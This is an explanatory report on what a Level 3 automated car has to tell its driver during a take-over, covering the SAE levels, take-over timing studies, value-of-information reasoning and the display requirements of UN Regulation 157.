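# What a Level 3 car must explain to its driver for a safe take-over

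## Level 3 driving and the take-over decision

A Level 3 car drives itself on certain roads and in certain conditions, which engineers call conditional automation. While the car is driving, the person in the driver's seat may read, watch a film or answer messages. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals the driver, who must take over within seconds. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams and withdrew it in January 2026.

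Taking over is difficult because the driver has only a few seconds, and a driver who has been looking at a phone knows almost nothing about the road ahead. The car's sensors have been recording that road all along, so the car could provide a lot of information, but the driver would need time to hear or read it.

### The SAE levels

SAE International (2021), an association of engineers, defines the levels of driving automation in its document J3016. The levels depend on whether the driver or the car does each of three tasks: steering and managing speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it, and stepping in when the automation cannot go on.

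| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in at the system's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Driver |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
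| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 look the same in the table because they differ only in where they work. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could. Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its manufacturer designed it for (engineers call these the "operational design domain").

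Each driving feature has its own level, so one car might offer Level 2 assistance on the open motorway, Level 3 in a jam and Level 4 in a car park. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could establish the level from outside. The label "Level 3" therefore describes the job that the manufacturer has given the driver and does not measure how well the car drives.

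Car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers all use the scheme, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that these groups do not always understand the levels as clearly as the scheme defines them. The paper also concludes that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme.

### What a Level 3 driver has to do

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road. SAE International says the user "need not supervise" the system while it is driving, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US car industry association, says the driver does not have to monitor the roadway, other road users or the performance of the feature.

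A Level 3 driver must be ready to take over. SAE International calls this readiness "receptivity" and compares it to the way people respond to a fire alarm. They don't monitor the alarm, but they notice when it sounds and leave the building. Similarly, a Level 3 driver may look away but must not sleep. A driver who falls asleep still has the role of driver but is failing to perform it.

Papers on take-overs sometimes overlook that a Level 3 driver need not supervise the automation. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), an otherwise careful essay, groups Level 3 with arrangements in which the human supervises the automation most of the time. That description fits Level 2, but at Level 3 it would imply that a driver who is reading, as the design allows, is neglecting a duty. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments, because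 participants who are told to keep an eye on the road have a different task from a Level 3 driver.

SAE International requires a Level 4 system to be able to bring the car to a safe stop whenever it needs to, but does not require this at Level 3. A stop that the car makes by itself because the driver has not responded is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto a hard shoulder if one is free, and a car may also brake to a halt in its lane with the hazard lights on as a last resort. A motorway lane is a poor place to stop, which is one reason the driver's response matters so much.

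### One take-over in order

SAE International gives the example of a car driving itself through a motorway jam while the driver watches a film. Emergency crews are sending everyone off at the exit because of a serious crash ahead. The system cannot follow their directions, so it issues a take-over request.

The take-over request might be a tone, a light, a vibration in the seat, a spoken phrase or several together. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of J3016, specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request, and it may slow down meanwhile. The lead time runs from the request until the point where the car would reach the hazard or its own limit.

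The driver looks up, puts the tablet on the passenger seat, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the brake. The driver then has to make sense of the brake lights, the cones and a figure in a bright jacket waving an arm, and work out whether just the lane or the whole carriageway is closed. Once it is clear that everyone is leaving at the exit, the driver has to check for a gap in the next lane and decide whether to brake or steer first before acting.

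In practice these steps overlap, and they can happen in the wrong order. A driver can grab the wheel and brake hard before understanding anything. Studies also measure take-over time to different end points, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) found in a review of 100 articles. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure the time until the first conscious input, typically turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose the conscious input because two earlier studies had found that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. That time is therefore a poor guide to whether the driver has understood the situation.

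Take-over time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A fast take-over can still be a bad one, so researchers judge take-over quality separately, by whether the driver then collides with something, brakes harshly or drifts out of the lane.

*Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (Ebel, 2023) separates scheduled take-over requests, where the system knows well ahead that a motorway exit or a road closure is coming, from imminent ones, such as when a broken-down car blocks the lane. Ebel expects imminent requests to become rarer as sensor range increases and cars exchange data, but notes that nobody is sure how often they occur now. The car has time to give the driver quite a long message before a scheduled take-over, but almost no time before an imminent one.

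### Taking over on request and taking over unasked

The take-over request required the driver at the crash scene to take control, so the driver only had to decide when and how to act, including whether to drive on or bring the car to a safe stop.

Drivers can also take over without being asked. Standardland's glossary entry *Level 3 ADS* allows for the user to intervene because of a request, a vehicle failure or "other reasons". SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over control as soon as the driver wants to drive, whereas a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has steered the car out of a fast, closely spaced convoy. Without a request, the driver must first decide whether anything is wrong.

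Judging by SAE International's examples, the driver's duty to act without a take-over request covers only vehicle failures that are hard to miss. If a front tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left, the driver should feel it and take over, but the driver need not notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

A silent failure, by contrast, is an automation error that the car does not detect and so does not announce. For example, the system might miss a motorcyclist and steer towards them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested such failures in a driving simulator in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. In every automated trial, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. But this was a Level 2 study, and the researchers had told their 24 participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they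 would need to intervene.

At Level 3 the system monitors its own performance, and the driver may be watching a film. A driver who glances up and sees a motorcyclist must still judge whether the car has detected the motorcyclist too. A display of what the car has detected might settle that question. It might also alarm the driver into taking the wheel from a car that was coping well, which puts an unprepared person in charge for no benefit. The aim is calibrated trust, in which the driver relies on the car neither more nor less than its abilities justify.

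The driver needs to know about the road after a take-over request, but about the car when deciding whether to take over without one. Information that helps with one of these decisions may therefore be useless for the other.

### Shared control and traded control

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared control, in which a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they work on it at different times. Take-overs mostly involve traded control, although much of the writing on them uses the phrase "shared control".

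George and colleagues had participants drive under both shared and traded control. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, and their combined force steered the car. Under traded control, the automation fully disengaged when the driver applied more than a slight torque (0.2 newton-metres), and it began to return only after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

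Level 3 driving is traded control, in which the system drives, then the driver, and later perhaps the system again. Yet *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) counts "switching control" as one of two branches of shared control, and *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) also classes the handover of driving authority at Level 3 as shared control. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists apply the term "shared control" to any imperfect automation in which a human still matters. SAE International would rather not use the word "control" here at all, because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it.

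With shared steering, drivers can constantly feel through the wheel how the automation is steering. A Level 3 driver has had no such feedback, possibly for half an hour, and has to understand the whole situation at the moment of the handover.

### Situation awareness and explanation

The usual name for "the whole picture" is situation awareness. In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley described it as having three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a parked sports car whose front wheel is turned outwards. A driver can see the wheel without understanding what it means, but a driver with good situation awareness realises that the car might be about to pull out and expects to have to brake.

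A warning does little for any of this beyond prompting the driver to look. It signals that something needs attention or action, and SAE International defines the take-over request as such an alert. An explanation goes beyond the signal to take over and tells the driver what the car perceives, why it acts or hands over, or what will happen next. Some messages do a bit of both, such as a voice that calls out "obstacle ahead", but a chime is clearly a warning. Ebel gives a clear example of an explanation, a spoken request that mentions a construction zone coming up on the right lane, with a limit of 50 km/h, and then asks the driver to take control.

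Artificial intelligence research uses "explanation" in a broader sense. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists several kinds, including heat maps that mark which parts of a camera image most influenced the driving software, tests of how the output changes if the image changes slightly, and sentences in plain language. Many of these help engineers understand why the software produced an output, but a driver with a few seconds left to take over wants to know what is in the lane. Passengers in fully automated cars, who never have to take over, have different needs.

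Even a plain sentence takes a long time to hear. Ebel's construction-zone message is 22 words when read aloud, which takes nearly nine seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, and the request to take control comes at the very end. According to Liang and colleagues, experiments commonly give a distracted driver seven seconds of lead time. A designer could shorten the message, turn it into a picture or start it sooner. Starting sooner helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that take-overs go better when the lead time comfortably exceeds what the driver needs but get worse when it is needlessly long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Because the lead time is limited and the driver also needs it to look at the road, the designer has to decide which information improves the driver's decision enough to justify the seconds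 it takes.

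## Theory of what a driver needs to know before taking over

A driver who takes over has to decide how to use the wheel and pedals. One can work out what the driver needs to know by listing the available actions and asking which facts separate the good ones from the bad.

### A lane closure behind a lorry

Suppose a Level 3 car is following a lorry at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a country that drives on the right. Roadworks have closed that lane ahead, but the lorry hides the cones. The car has just picked up a radio warning from a works vehicle. It cannot drive through a temporary layout, so it issues a take-over request with seven seconds of lead time, or about 155 metres. Another car is overtaking on the left at 120 km/h and is 40 metres behind.

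The driver could pull out at once, which would probably cause a crash. The overtaking car gains about 11 metres every second, so it will draw level in just under four seconds and be clear in about five. A driver who waits for it then has two seconds left to pull out before the cones, or more if they slow down while waiting. The driver could also brake firmly (4 m/s²), which would stop the car from 80 km/h in about 62 metres but leave it standing in a motorway lane.

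The choice depends mainly on the closed lane and the overtaking car, and a driver who has just looked up from a film can see neither. The lorry is in plain view, so the system does not need to announce it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, tested 41 people in a similar situation in a driving simulator. The car was travelling at 100 km/h when roadworks blocked the leftmost of four lanes, and the driver had to slow down and move right among slower traffic. Lead times ranged from four to ten seconds. The paper's figures imply about 350 crashes in 1,312 take-overs, more than a quarter.

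To predict those crashes, Sun and colleagues built a computer model of a driver with three human limits. The simulated driver misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that grow quickly in view, and acts after a delay. For a vehicle at distance r, the error in the judged distance has a standard deviation of

σ(r) = min( √(σ₀² + (k·r)²), σ_max )

where σ₀ is the error at close range, k sets how fast the error grows with distance and σ_max is its ceiling. The model re-estimates all three limits from the last half-second of driving. In a sample of 200 crashes, it predicted 89.5% at least half a second ahead, while a version without the limits managed 41.5%. The sample contained only crashes, so the result gives no idea of how many false alarms the model would raise.

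If the model is roughly right, a message about the overtaking car could make up for the driver's poor judgement of distance, because the Level 3 car has measured the gap. But listening to the message might add to the delay.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used separate multiple-choice questions to test each of the three levels of situation awareness. Questions about the lane closure can be divided the same way.

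| Level of situation awareness | What the driver must learn | What can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | This lane is closed beyond the lorry. A car is coming up on the left. The Level 3 car is still steering and holding 80 km/h. | Who closed the lane and why. How the car found out. The lorry. |
| Understanding | Following the lorry is no way through. The left lane is open but not free yet. | Why the automation cannot handle temporary layouts. |
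| Anticipating | The cones are seven seconds away. The overtaking car will be past in five. The Level 3 car will begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if nobody takes over. | How long the roadworks are. The effect on the arrival time. |

The driver does not need to hear everything in the middle column. A driver who learns that the lane is closed and a car is on the left will usually work out the rest. The time left is harder to omit, since the driver cannot see the cones and so cannot judge how far away they are. What the car is doing now also matters, because a driver who wrongly believes it is already braking may wait too long.

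Most published schemes for explaining automated cars start from the car's behaviour. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) links perception to the action the car has chosen and understanding to the reason for it. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a model by Chen and colleagues, in which people need to know a machine's current actions and plans, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicts. These schemes suit a car that will keep driving. When the driver has to take over, the car's plans will soon no longer apply, so the reasoning behind them is of little use.

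*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) comes closer to what a take-over requires. It proposes explaining how the car interprets the objects around it and what the car and other road users are likely to do next. Such an explanation would include the overtaking car.

### The Joint Research Centre's questions

*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides an automated car into five layers. Localisation works out where the car is on its map. Scene understanding detects other road users and predicts their movements. Path planning chooses a manoeuvre, control carries it out, and user interaction handles communication with people. For each layer, the report lists the questions that an explanation might have to answer.

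They also named three audiences for explanations: road users inside and outside the car; engineers; and regulators, insurers and accident investigators. They did not assign the questions to these audiences. The table below lists their questions in shortened form, sorted by whether the driver in the lane-closure example could act on the answer.

| Layer | A driver could use the answer within seconds | The answer serves engineers or investigators |
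|---|---|---|
| Localisation | How close is the car to leaving the area it has mapped? | Is the position accurate enough? How will the system behave off the map? Does it notice its own failures and stay safe? |
| Scene understanding | Has the car detected and located every moving object? How certain is it about what they are doing and will do? How close are light or weather to its limits? | How will the software interpret new situations? Did it learn to handle rare ones? Does it notice its own failures and stay safe? Does it detect attempts to deceive it? |
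| Path planning | Where will the car go next? Can it still reach a safe state? | Why did it choose this manoeuvre? Where will it go in the longer term? |
| Control | Can the car still reach a safe state? | Can it physically follow the planned path? |
| User interaction | None | Has the system understood the user's question or command? How certain is it that the user understands the explanation? |

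Some of these placements are debatable. A driver who is wondering whether to take over without being asked may well want to know why the car is braking, but after a take-over request the answer comes too late to help. Seven seconds is also too short for the conversation that the questions about user interaction would require.

Even the questions in the driver's column need translating into terms a driver can use. "How certain is the system about the dynamic objects?" concerns the car's performance, and a percentage would be a poor answer for a driver about to change lanes, who wants to know whether there is a car on the left. The list has no question about which lane is free, and only the questions about the system's limits come close to covering how much time remains. The list is a good inventory of what an automated car should be able to account for, but it was not derived from the driver's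 task.

The right-hand column is still important after a crash. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, discuss the hypothetical case of Molly, a girl hit by an empty self-driving car with no witnesses. Investigators would want to know what the car had detected and which road rules it had applied. They would have weeks to study the answer, so it could be as technical as necessary. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, later extended the scheme with a system management layer that covers faults and data recording. This layer is also mainly for people who examine the car afterwards.

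### When a message is worth the delay

The car could give the driver dozens of true facts about the lane closure. A value-of-information test is one way to choose among them. A message is worth giving if improving the driver's choice is expected to prevent more harm than the message's delay is expected to cause.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes the test, which comes from work for NASA in the 1990s. Flight engineers watching the Space Shuttle's engines sometimes had to decide very quickly whether to continue or halt a burn, and their screens were crowded with readings. For each extra reading, Horvitz and Barry calculated how good the engineer's best decision would be with and without it, judging both decisions against everything the computer knew. They then allowed for the time the engineer needed to read it. A reading that would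 not change the engineer's action had zero value before counting the delay.

For a take-over, the test can be written as

(p₀ − p₁) × H > (q₁ − q₀) × K

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a wrong choice without and with the message, and H is the harm from a wrong choice. Similarly, q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities of acting too late without and with the message, and K is the harm from acting too late.

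The figures below for the message "car on left" are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They assume that all crashes are equally bad and that the message delays the driver's action by half a second, during which the car covers 11 metres.

| Illustrative crashes per 100 take-overs | Seven seconds of lead time | Three seconds of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pulls out into the overtaking car, without the message | 10 | 10 |
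| Driver pulls out into the overtaking car, with the message | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes prevented by the better choice | 7 | 7 |
| Extra crashes from acting half a second later | 2 | 9 |
| Net effect of the message | 5 fewer | 2 more |

The message passes the test when the driver has seven seconds but fails when the driver has three, although its wording and benefit are the same. The delay matters more with three seconds because the cones are only 67 metres away and firm braking takes up 62 of those metres, so the 11 metres lost to the delay are hard to recover.

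By contrast, "this lane is closed for resurfacing" is no better than "this lane is closed" at any lead time. The reason for the closure does not change what the driver should do, so the extra words only take up time.

The test also has to count crashes caused by wrong messages. If the car sometimes announces that the left lane is free when it is not, some drivers who would otherwise have checked the mirror will pull out without looking. The resulting crashes raise p₁ and could cancel the benefit.

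Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply similar reasoning to explanations of AI systems in general. They prove that an explanation does not help an ideal decision-maker who already has the AI system's output and all the facts from which the explanation was computed. Explanations can therefore help people only because people use the facts they have imperfectly.

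The driver at the lane closure is worse off than the people in that proof because the cones are out of sight. A message about the cones would therefore tell the driver something new, which could help even an ideal driver. The driver could see the overtaking car in the mirror, so a message about it mainly saves the time needed to check and reduces the risk of missing the car by not looking.

Guo and colleagues also suggest comparing the best result someone could expect knowing all the facts with the best they could expect knowing none of them. If the two are almost equal, no explanation can help much. For example, if the motorway behind the Level 3 car were empty, braking to a stop would be safe whatever was happening on the left, and the message about the overtaking car would lose most of its value.

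### A model of decisions about a car's suggestions

The test assumes that a driver who receives a useful fact will act on it sensibly. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2025) examined how far this is true when the car suggests an action that may be wrong.

Their model starts from perceived gain, which is how good or bad a driver considers an outcome, in terms of safety and time saved, on a scale from −10 to 10. The "actual achieved gain" is the total, over all of a driver's decisions, of

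p × G + (1 − p) × G′

where p is the car's accuracy, G is the perceived gain of the decision if the car's suggestion is right, and G′ is the perceived gain if the suggestion is wrong. The "optimal perceived gain" is the highest total that any set of decisions could reach. The gap between the two measures how far the driver falls short.

The perceived gains came from a survey in which 315 people in China rated decisions about choosing a route, overtaking, and avoiding another vehicle at a junction. When the car rightly advised avoiding the other vehicle, doing so scored 5.57 on average, and driving on scored −3.96. When the car rightly advised driving on, doing so scored 2.77, and avoiding the other vehicle scored 0.25.

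With these averages, whether the driver should follow the car's advice depends on the car's accuracy. Suppose a car with 90% accuracy advises driving on. Following the advice is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.1, and avoiding anyway is worth about 0.8. At 60% accuracy the values are about 0.1 and 2.4, so the driver should ignore the advice. Following it becomes the better choice above about 79% accuracy. At the lane closure, a driver told that the left lane is free would need some idea of how often such messages are right.

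Zhang and colleagues then ran two simulator experiments with 54 people each. In the first, participants had as long as they liked to decide and took 3.5 seconds on average. Their gain was 15.4% below the optimum. In the second, the researchers limited the decision time.

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

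Hurried participants relied on simple rules. They followed the car's suggestion more often when there was a risk of collision, and chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or picking a route. One reported "no time to think but to press what I hear".

The achieved gain also correlated with how often participants made the objectively correct decision (0.77 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second). This suggests that the score is meaningful, although the perceived gains came from the survey, not from the drivers whose decisions the model scored.

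The experiments tested only the decision, since participants watched a monitor and pressed one of two keys, with no car to steer or mirrors to check. In the second experiment, timing began only after the voice had finished speaking, but in a real take-over, listening would also use up lead time. A follow-up with eight people added beeps before the suggestions that drivers had tended to handle badly. They reached 79.0% of the optimum, compared with 29.0% without beeps and 40.5% with beeps before every suggestion. This is encouraging, but eight people are too few to show much.

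For the lane closure, the model implies that a driver with very little time will probably do whatever the voice suggests. The driver can act on a command such as "brake" immediately, but has to think for a moment to use a fact such as "car on left". A hurried driver is also unlikely to notice if the command is wrong.

### Complete and understandable explanations

Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe a trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how well people can understand it, which they call interpretability. An exhaustive and perfectly faithful explanation may be incomprehensible, while a very simple one may be useless.

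How much explanation is enough depends on who receives it and what they need it for. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. At the lane closure, the recipient is an ordinary driver who has been watching a film, the context is seven seconds on a motorway, and the goal is to get past the cones safely. "Lane closed, car on left" is nearly complete for that goal, though an engineer would find it far too brief.

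Human memory also limits how much a driver can take in. Horvitz and Barry cite a 1965 study that found people could not hold and reason about more than two concepts at once in distracting surroundings. This suggests that a third fact might make a driver forget one of the first two, though a laboratory result that old is not a design rule for cars.

A short message can be dangerous if it leaves out the wrong thing. "Lane closed, move left" is easier to understand than "lane closed, car on left", and every driver would know what to do, but some would hit the car overtaking on the left. Before recommending a manoeuvre, the system has to account for everything that could make it unsafe, even if the driver never hears the details.

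NASA's engineers partly avoided the trade-off with a display that showed a short summary of each engine system and expanded it when something went wrong. Each summary stayed in the same part of the screen so that nobody had to search for it. A car could similarly give the driver two facts immediately, offer the reason for the closure later, and store the full record for investigators. This works only if those two facts are the ones the driver needs, because the driver will not have time to ask for more.

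### Whether the driver has anything to decide

One could object that this is irrelevant at Level 3, because the driver has to obey a take-over request whether or not the reasons are convincing. SAE International's fire-alarm comparison supports this objection, since people respond to a fire alarm without first asking what is burning.

The objection is right that a driver who must take over anyway gains little from hearing why the automation has reached its limit. But the request only determines who will drive. In the simulator of Sun and colleagues, pressing the brake pedal gave the driver full control of speed and steering, but the driver still had to find a gap and change lanes. Knowing where the hazard is would help a driver do that.

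A defender of the objection might reply that the car should then give a second instruction, such as "brake" or "wait, then move left". This could work well when the car is nearly always right, given how hurried people behaved in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. However, a car that could reliably choose the manoeuvre could often carry it out too, so there would be less reason to hand over. At the lane closure, the car has measured the speed of the overtaking car but cannot interpret the temporary layout. It can therefore give the driver a reliable fact about the left lane, but not a complete course of action.

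### What only experiments can settle

The illustrative figures for "car on left" depend on a guess that the message delays the driver by half a second. Horvitz and Barry left it to psychologists to estimate such delays, which cannot be derived from theory. Measured take-over times alone do not isolate the delay either, because they combine listening, looking, moving and deciding.

It is also uncertain how often a message changes what drivers do. Guo and colleagues distinguish an explanation's theoretical value from its effect on real decisions, which researchers can measure only by comparing people who receive it with people who do not. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Most such studies do not involve taking over a car in seven seconds, so the result may not apply to drivers, but it is a reason not to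 assume that a sensible message will work. Researchers also need to test wording, since "car on left" might make some drivers look left and others steer left.

A driver who knows more about the situation may still not drive better. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that situation awareness and spare mental capacity help predict how well people take over in distinct and complementary ways. A message from the car could improve situation awareness while using up spare mental capacity, and a quiz about the road would not detect that loss. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lists communicating the car's status and the request to intervene among the key areas for future research.

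The answer could change whether a message is worth giving. If drivers can listen while they put down the tablet and reach for the wheel, "car on left" might delay them very little, and it would then be worth saying even with three seconds left.

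## What the law requires a Level 3 car to tell its driver

In much of the world, a Level 3 car needs official approval before it goes on sale, and the approval rules set the minimum it must tell the driver during a take-over. These rules show what regulators chose to require, but they are poor evidence of what drivers need, because a time limit in a regulation is not a measurement of how people behave.

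### UN Regulation 157

The main legal text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems". Drivers can use these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

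The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, but not the United States or China. It also lists amendments that the UN notified between October 2023 and January 2026. The Council of the European Union then named the regulation among the many up for amendment in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the amendments adopted that month clarify that existing regulations still apply to cars with automated driving systems. A manufacturer seeking approval today would have to check the 2023 wording against these later changes.

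### From the request to the stop

Paragraph 5.4 of the 2023 text covers the take-over request, or "transition demand". The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand over control, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation to the approval authority.

The timing of a take-over request depends on its cause. For a planned event, which the car knows about in advance, such as the exit on its route, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver never responded. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry. It must also issue a request immediately if it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

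| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Switch off entertainment on its own screens. Keep driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the signal. Add a vibration or other physical warning, unless the car is stationary. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over. Make the signal more urgent, for instance by flashing the picture in red. Turn on the hazard lights. |
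| During the manoeuvre | Aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except for very short jolts or after a severe failure. Stop in the safest place it can reach. |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until the driver acts. Keep it unavailable until the driver restarts the engine. |

Paragraph 5.4 sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start it immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

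For a planned event, the driver gets more than the ten seconds often mistaken for a guaranteed lead time. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to brake to a stop at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, which gives the driver about 14.5 seconds at constant speed. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 201 metres and 12 seconds.

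For an unplanned event, the driver may get much less time. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds at that speed. However, Regulation 157 does not depend on the driver reacting in time, because it requires the system to keep operating after the request and to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

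The rules as written give reasonable protection to a driver who does nothing for a few seconds. The risk increases when the driver takes over before understanding what is happening on the road. Whether ten seconds is enough time for that is a question for experiments.

### Checks on the driver

Paragraph 6.1 requires the car to check that somebody is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a take-over request. It must also check for signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a take-over request.

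Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after passing a check could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and ten seconds of the request. The car could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it started a minimum risk manoeuvre. A manufacturer may set stricter limits.

The availability check shows only that the driver is awake and in the seat. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so the car counts them as available even though they may not know what is happening on the road. Level 3 is designed to allow this.

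Paragraph 6.3 adds a check on attention at the handover. After a request, the system may switch off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is "attentive". The driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, that their eyes are on the rear-view mirrors, or that their head is mainly turned towards the driving task. A driver who has looked ahead but never checked a mirror therefore passes this check. Once the system switches off, it may not hand over to another function that continuously steers or manages speed, although emergency braking stays available.

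The rule on entertainment also has a gap, because it covers only the car's own displays. A take-over request stops a film on the central screen but not one on the driver's tablet.

### A picture of hands on a steering wheel

Under paragraph 6.4 of Regulation 157, the car must indicate to the driver whether the system is on, any relevant failure, a take-over request, a minimum risk manoeuvre, an emergency manoeuvre and a lane change, if the system can make one. The instruction to take over must be "intuitive and unambiguous" and include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, which "may be accompanied by additional explanatory text or warning symbols".

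Because the law uses the words "may be", the car must convey that the driver has to take over, but it need not give the reason or convey anything about the lanes, the traffic or the hazard.

Failures are a partial exception, because the car must give at least a visual signal for a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation. The driver should therefore learn that something is wrong with the car. But when a car with no fault reaches roadworks, it does not have to tell the driver about them.

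Paragraph 8 does require a data recorder to log the reason for each take-over request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure, and the time to within a second. These categories are broad, and "unplanned event" would be little help to a driver. Still, the regulation guarantees investigators some account of why the car handed over control, even though the driver may get none.

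Paragraph 6.4 requires even less information for drivers who wonder whether to take over without a request. While the system is operating normally, it must show a constant signal, such as a steering wheel with the letter "A". It does not have to show which vehicles it has detected, and the signal stays the same during a silent failure.

In the example of the lane closure behind the lorry, the car has seven seconds of lead time. Under these rules, it would show the driver a picture of hands and be vibrating the wheel or seat by the fourth second. If the driver does nothing, the car has to brake for the blocked lane during the request, because it would reach the cones before the ten-second wait ends.

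If the driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and looks ahead, the system may switch off at once, while the cones are still hidden and the overtaking car is still approaching on the left. Because the driver's car is approved for more than 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires it to have sensors that cover the lanes behind it. It has therefore probably detected the overtaking car, but the regulation does not require it to tell the driver about it.

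Paragraph 6.3 allows the car to weaken or block the driver's steering input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It could in principle resist a swerve into the overtaking car without giving any message. But this is also optional, and it applies while the driver is overriding an active system, so it would not help a driver who pulled out after the system had switched off.

### Is the minimum enough?

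There are good reasons for requiring so little. A driver can take in a picture at a glance, whereas Ebel's spoken construction-zone message would fill most of the ten seconds. A picture also works in any language and looks much the same in a hire car as in the driver's own, though the regulation accepts other designs if the manufacturer can show that they are adequate and equally easy to perceive.

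An instruction to take over is also hard to get wrong, whereas an explanation may be false because it depends on the same sensors and software that have just reached their limit. An instruction is simpler to approve too, because an engineer can check that the picture appears and that the vibration starts within four seconds, while nobody can check every explanation that a car might give about every road.

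The argument against the minimum is that the picture shows only who will drive. At the lane closure, a driver who responds to it promptly and correctly can still pull out into the overtaking car.

Some explanations are short enough to give even when the driver must take over quickly. "Lane closed" takes about a second to say. The regulation already permits warning symbols, and a roadworks symbol that drivers know from road signs would work in any language. Leaving the explanation optional also makes cars less uniform. One manufacturer may show the cause and another may not, so a driver who changes cars has to learn which to expect.

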